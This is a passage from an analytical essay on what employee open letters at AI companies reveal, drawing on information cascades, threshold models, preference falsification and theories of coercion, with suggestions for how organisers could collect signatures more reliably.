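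Under the formula, a varied group of signers can count for more than a larger group from one company. Suppose 100 people sign at each of two companies, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each company and none between them. Each company then contributes about 9 independent judgments, so the 200 signers provide about 18, nearly twice as many as 747 signers from one company. This is a good reason to take agreement between rivals seriously, as admirers of *Pacing the Frontier* did. But researchers at rival AI companies often have similar training and have sometimes worked together, so assuming zero correlation between companies is too optimistic.

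### Copying earlier signers

Opinions can also become correlated because people watch one another. Just two people can start an information cascade, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

Suppose employees decide one at a time whether to sign a letter, and each can see all earlier decisions. Signing is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each employee has private evidence that points to the correct choice 70% of the time. If what she knows favors neither choice, she tosses a coin.

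The first employee follows her own evidence. The second does the same if hers agrees with the first employee's choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both make the same choice, the third should copy them whatever her own evidence says, because hers can at most cancel out the first employee's, and the second employee's choice still favors copying. The fourth knows that the third would have copied in any case, so she learns nothing from the third and copies too, as does everyone after her. If the first two make different choices, these cancel out and the third employee decides as if she were the first.

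| Evidence of the first two employees | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 49% | Everyone makes the right choice |
| First correct, second mistaken | 21% | Half the time everyone makes the right choice; otherwise the third starts afresh |
| First mistaken, second correct | 21% | Half the time everyone makes the wrong choice; otherwise the third starts afresh |
| Both mistaken | 9% | Everyone makes the wrong choice |

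After two people have chosen, the chance that a cascade towards the wrong choice has started is 19.5%, and the chance that no cascade has started is 21%. If none has, the next two people face the same odds, so the eventual chance of a wrong cascade is 0.195/(1 − 0.21), or about 25%. One employee deciding alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a thousand employees who watch each other are only slightly more reliable than one. Eleven who decided separately and took a majority vote would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

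A quorum gives little protection in a cascade, because the hundredth signature follows almost automatically from the first few. The problem can be worse if the best-informed person decides first. If her evidence is even slightly more reliable than the others', the second person defers to her immediately, and the whole company relies on what one person knows. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the people with the least reliable evidence to decide first. Organisers, however, have a reason to collect prominent names early, because those names persuade others.

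Hiding names doesn't prevent a cascade either. In the model, a cascade can start even if people see only the difference between the number who have accepted and the number who have refused.

Real letters differ from the model in ways that may help or hurt. Colleagues can explain their reasons to each other, which spreads the evidence as well as the decision. But people can see only who signed, not who declined, because someone whose name is missing may never have read the letter. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of later research, notes that watching others can pool information efficiently but can also stop people from learning anything. A fast-growing letter is therefore not necessarily a cascade.

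A cascade should be easy to break because it depends on what a few early people knew. One new public fact can end it, even one weaker than a single employee's private evidence. Agreement based on punishment or shared financial interests is sturdier and gets stronger as more people join. OpenAI's directors kept their evidence private, so there was no test of whether signers were copying one another. If the directors had published it on the Monday and signers had quickly withdrawn, copying would have been a likely explanation for many of the signatures.

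### Waiting for enough company

Employees may also wait for others because acting in a small group is dangerous. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) described each person by a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. The threshold combines everything that makes acting more or less attractive to that person. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it. Similarly, an AI researcher on an employer-sponsored visa probably has a higher threshold than a colleague with permanent residence.

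His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, but the same reasoning applies to a protest. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts. The person with threshold 1 then joins, those two are enough to bring in the next person, and so on until all 100 take part.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the person with a threshold of 0 still starts, but everyone else needs at least two others to act before joining, so the protest ends with one protester. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, and a survey would barely show a difference between the two crowds. Yet an observer would probably call the first crowd radical and the second a sensible group with one troublemaker.

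The number of people who join is therefore a poor measure of how many care. A failed letter may have needed only one or two more early signers, and a huge one may include many people who would not have signed alone. The example is unusually sensitive to small changes because everyone follows their threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can reduce this sensitivity. In the second crowd, one person joining on impulse would restart the sequence.

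People respond only to the participation they can see. A company that restricts the channels employees use to find one another, as Google reportedly did after Maven, can therefore make a protest smaller without changing anyone's opinion.

### Private doubt and public agreement

In a cascade, people sign because the earlier signatures have persuaded them. With preference falsification, they sign, or stay silent, without being persuaded.

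Employees can hide their opposition to an employer. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the same behaviour to explain why some revolutions take everyone by surprise. People who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. A government that appears secure can then suddenly lose its support after a small and perhaps accidental rise in visible opposition. The blunt public statements that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may have been a milder case of this.

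Pressure can also make a protest look unanimous when it isn't. If people wrongly believe that their colleagues disagree with them, they may all hide the same opinion. What people say in public can then be the opposite of what most of them think, which is why secret ballots sometimes produce surprising results, as The Hindu explains.

A near-unanimous count of signatures can reveal little about how many people disagree. At OpenAI, 23 people didn't sign the November 2023 letter. Even if we assume that 1% of the letter's supporters failed to sign because they were ill, asleep or away, we can't work out the number of opponents without knowing how many opponents signed against their own judgment.

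| Share of opponents who signed anyway | Opponents among the 770 employees |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 31 |
| 90% | 170 |
| 97% | Nearly all |

If 90% of opponents signed and 17 of the 23 non-signers were opponents, then 153 of the 747 signers were opponents too. The 90% and the 17 are hypothetical, and nothing in the interviews or testimony suggests that nearly everyone secretly opposed the letter. But some employees said they felt pressure, so the number of opponents may have been well above 23. The count alone can't show how many there were. Anonymous interviews are better evidence, even with only a few people, because the interviewees had less reason to pretend.

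### Whose pressure is coercion

Pressure to sign can make signatures less informative even when the pressure isn't morally wrong. Philosophers who ask when pressure counts as coercion usually start with threats. Kiener's *Coercion* summarises Robert Nozick's 1969 account, in which a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than some baseline if she doesn't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off than the baseline if she does. The baseline can be what normally happens or what morally ought to happen.

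In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip the next day's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because the owner has no right to beat anyone. Nozick chose the baseline that the recipient would prefer, so he considered it a threat. Alan Wertheimer's account also uses a moral baseline, and adds that a threat coerces someone only if she is morally entitled to give in to it. If a person is told to kill somebody or have her flowers trampled, she is not entitled to kill, so the threat does not coerce her.

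An engineer who refuses to sign may lose a colleague's friendship, but nobody has a right to another person's friendship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes mere disapproval and emotional manipulation from the narrower sense of coercion it discusses. According to Kiener, some philosophers disagree and argue that strong social expectations can coerce people, for example into donating a kidney to a relative. A manager's threat of a bad performance review is a much clearer case of coercion, because an employee is entitled to a review based on her work. No report describes a manager at OpenAI making such a threat, so the evidence doesn't establish coercion in the baseline sense, even if some employees had good reason to be afraid.

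A company that threatens to fire people for signing a letter is threatening to take away jobs they should be able to keep. US labour law supports this view when the letter concerns working conditions. However, an employer can tell people to do their normal duties or lose their jobs, and moralised accounts of coercion don't treat this as coercive. A threat to fire someone for refusing military work is harder to classify if the company was doing none when it hired them. Google's dismissals after the 2024 sit-ins are also harder to judge than punishment for signing a letter, because occupying an office interferes with other people's work.

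OpenAI's old exit agreement, which put departing employees' shares at risk unless they promised not to criticise the company, resembles Nozick's example. Employees had already earned the shares, so by the moral baseline the agreement was a threat. But if putting the shares at risk was standard procedure, the company could have described letting people keep them as an offer.

OpenAI's directors normally expected the staff to keep working, so the letter was a threat by the statistical baseline. It seems not to have been a threat by the moral baseline, because a board has no right to its employees' future labour. Each employee was free to resign, and on this defence the letter was 747 people using that right together.

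The defence is strong but incomplete, because people are sometimes not allowed to do together what each may do alone. For example, each shop can set its own prices, but competing shops can't legally agree on a price. Employees have a better case for combining than shops do, since one employee can rarely bargain with a large company on equal terms. But OpenAI's staff were also threatening a nonprofit board that had duties to the public.

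The content of a demand can matter too. According to Kiener, some philosophers think a lawful threat is illegitimate if it is wrongly connected to the demand. Blackmail is the usual example. A person may lawfully report a crime, but it is not acceptable to threaten to report it unless the criminal joins a medical trial. Employees can reasonably make their continued work depend on who runs the company, so the OpenAI demand doesn't look like blackmail. It would have been closer to blackmail if they had asked the directors to hide evidence of a dangerous product.

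Wertheimer's extra condition concerns whether the directors were entitled to give in. They probably were if they thought saving the company would serve its mission. If they were convinced Altman's return would seriously endanger the public, they may have had a duty to let the staff leave. Wertheimer also accepted that there are several useful baselines and that the right one depends on what is at issue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. The questions of whether the staff wronged the board and whether the board made a free decision may therefore have different answers.

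Other philosophers define coercion without asking whether the threat is legitimate. On their view, a police officer who orders an armed man to drop his gun or be shot is coercing him, though legitimately. They could say that OpenAI's staff coerced the board and still approve of what the staff did.

The staff may have been partly bluffing, which raises another problem. In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, Anderson rejects the view that a threat is wrong only because the threatened act would be wrong. He argues that a believable bluff threat to do harm is likely to be worse than a deliberately false warning about harm from another source. If that applies here, an employee who falsely threatened to leave did something worse than one who falsely warned that customers would leave. Resigning may not count as harm in his sense, but the right to resign does not automatically justify a false threat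 to do so.

The joint-right defence works for employees who sincerely meant to leave, but it does not justify frightening colleagues into signing. It also does not show whether dismissing Altman was a mistake, because a board can give in to a legitimate threat without learning anything about who was right.

### The conditions under which people signed

The main letters differed in what signers could see, what they could hide and how long they had to think.

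| Letter | Count visible | Names | Superiors | Signers' own money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | At least once the press had the letter | Not reported | Executives defended the project | Little at stake | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Yes, and it rose all day | Visible to colleagues | Murati and Sutskever signed | Often millions of dollars, in favour of signing | Less than a day for most |
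| Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | Yes | About half hidden from the public | None known to have signed | Little at stake | About a day before OpenAI made its deal |
| Google, April 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed, but top management wanted the contract | Little at stake | Google signed the contract a day after receiving the letter |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Yes, once published | About a quarter hidden on the first day | Anthropic's chief executive and other leaders signed | A slowdown might reduce the value of their shares | Not reported |

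OpenAI employees signed their November 2023 letter under the worst conditions for independent judgment. The 747 signatures are strong evidence that the staff were ready to act together, but weak evidence about Altman.

The February 2026 letter is better evidence of what its signers believed. They had no obvious financial reason to sign, and they could hide their names if they feared their managers. The public count of signatures could still have influenced them, and everyone had been exposed to the same news about the fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon. But the signers made up less than 1% of the two companies' combined staff, so even sincere signatures don't show what most of their colleagues thought.

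*Pacing the Frontier* suggests that a superior's signature is not enough to make everyone sign, since most of Anthropic's staff did not follow their chief executive on the first day. At OpenAI in 2023, employees also had shares to protect and feared that their company was about to collapse. The July letter's main weakness as evidence is still its vague wording.

The Maven letter falls somewhere between independent judgment and herding. Employees had weeks to argue about it and executives publicly answered their questions, which should have reduced thoughtless copying. Signers were also opposing their managers, so pressure from above would have lowered the count. The likely distortion came from colleagues reacting to the same alarming post.

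### What organisers can do, and what it costs

Secret ballots are the best remedy for preference falsification. If neither managers nor colleagues can find out how someone voted, nobody can punish them for it. But a secret vote puts less pressure on an employer than a list of names, because no identifiable person has promised to act. Organisers can reduce this problem by holding the ballot first and asking for names only if it passes. People who voted no would still face some pressure to sign, but everyone would know that some employees had voted no. A secret ballot also doesn't change the evidence voters have or the company shares they own.

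Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a group prone to cascades may do better if nobody sees the early choices until enough people have made them. In the earlier example, organisers could collect eleven decisions before publishing any. The majority of those eleven would be wrong only 8% of the time, so later employees would have a much more reliable guide.

The drawback of hiding the count is that many people need to see it before they feel safe. If organisers hid it from Granovetter's original crowd, only the person with a threshold of 0 would act. A conditional signature solves this problem by letting each person say privately how many others must sign before she will. Even in the altered crowd, an organiser who knew all the thresholds could see that everyone would act if everyone else did. Somebody has to hold this information, though encrypted escrow can limit how much they learn.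 Organisers also lose the excitement of a rising total, which can help a letter that deserves support.

A delay gives people time to read the letter, ask for evidence and hear the other side. If OpenAI's staff had waited two days, they might have learned more about the board's reasons, or more of them might have accepted offers from competitors. Google could have signed its classified contract while its employees were still thinking. Organisers who can't wait could at least let people withdraw their signatures until the letter is published. This adds little delay, but the employer will take a threat less seriously if signatories can still withdraw.

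Organisers can also ask each signer to write down, before she sees anyone else's answer, what she has seen for herself and why she supports the letter. In the cascade model, this would let later people use earlier signers' evidence instead of inferring it from their signatures, so a long run of contrary evidence could reverse an early mistake. Readers could also distinguish signers who had run a safety test from those who had only heard about it. The comments published with *Pacing the Frontier* partly served this purpose by revealing how much the signers disagreed. But written reasons take time, may expose confidential information and can identify an anonymous signer from what she knows. They also reveal disagreements, which an employer can use to argue that the group has no common demand.

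For a decision as serious as a joint resignation, the best order would be to circulate the evidence, collect reasons separately, hold a secret conditional vote, and then publish the names only if enough people agree. This could easily take a week. Employees who expect to have only a day need to agree on the procedure before the dispute begins.
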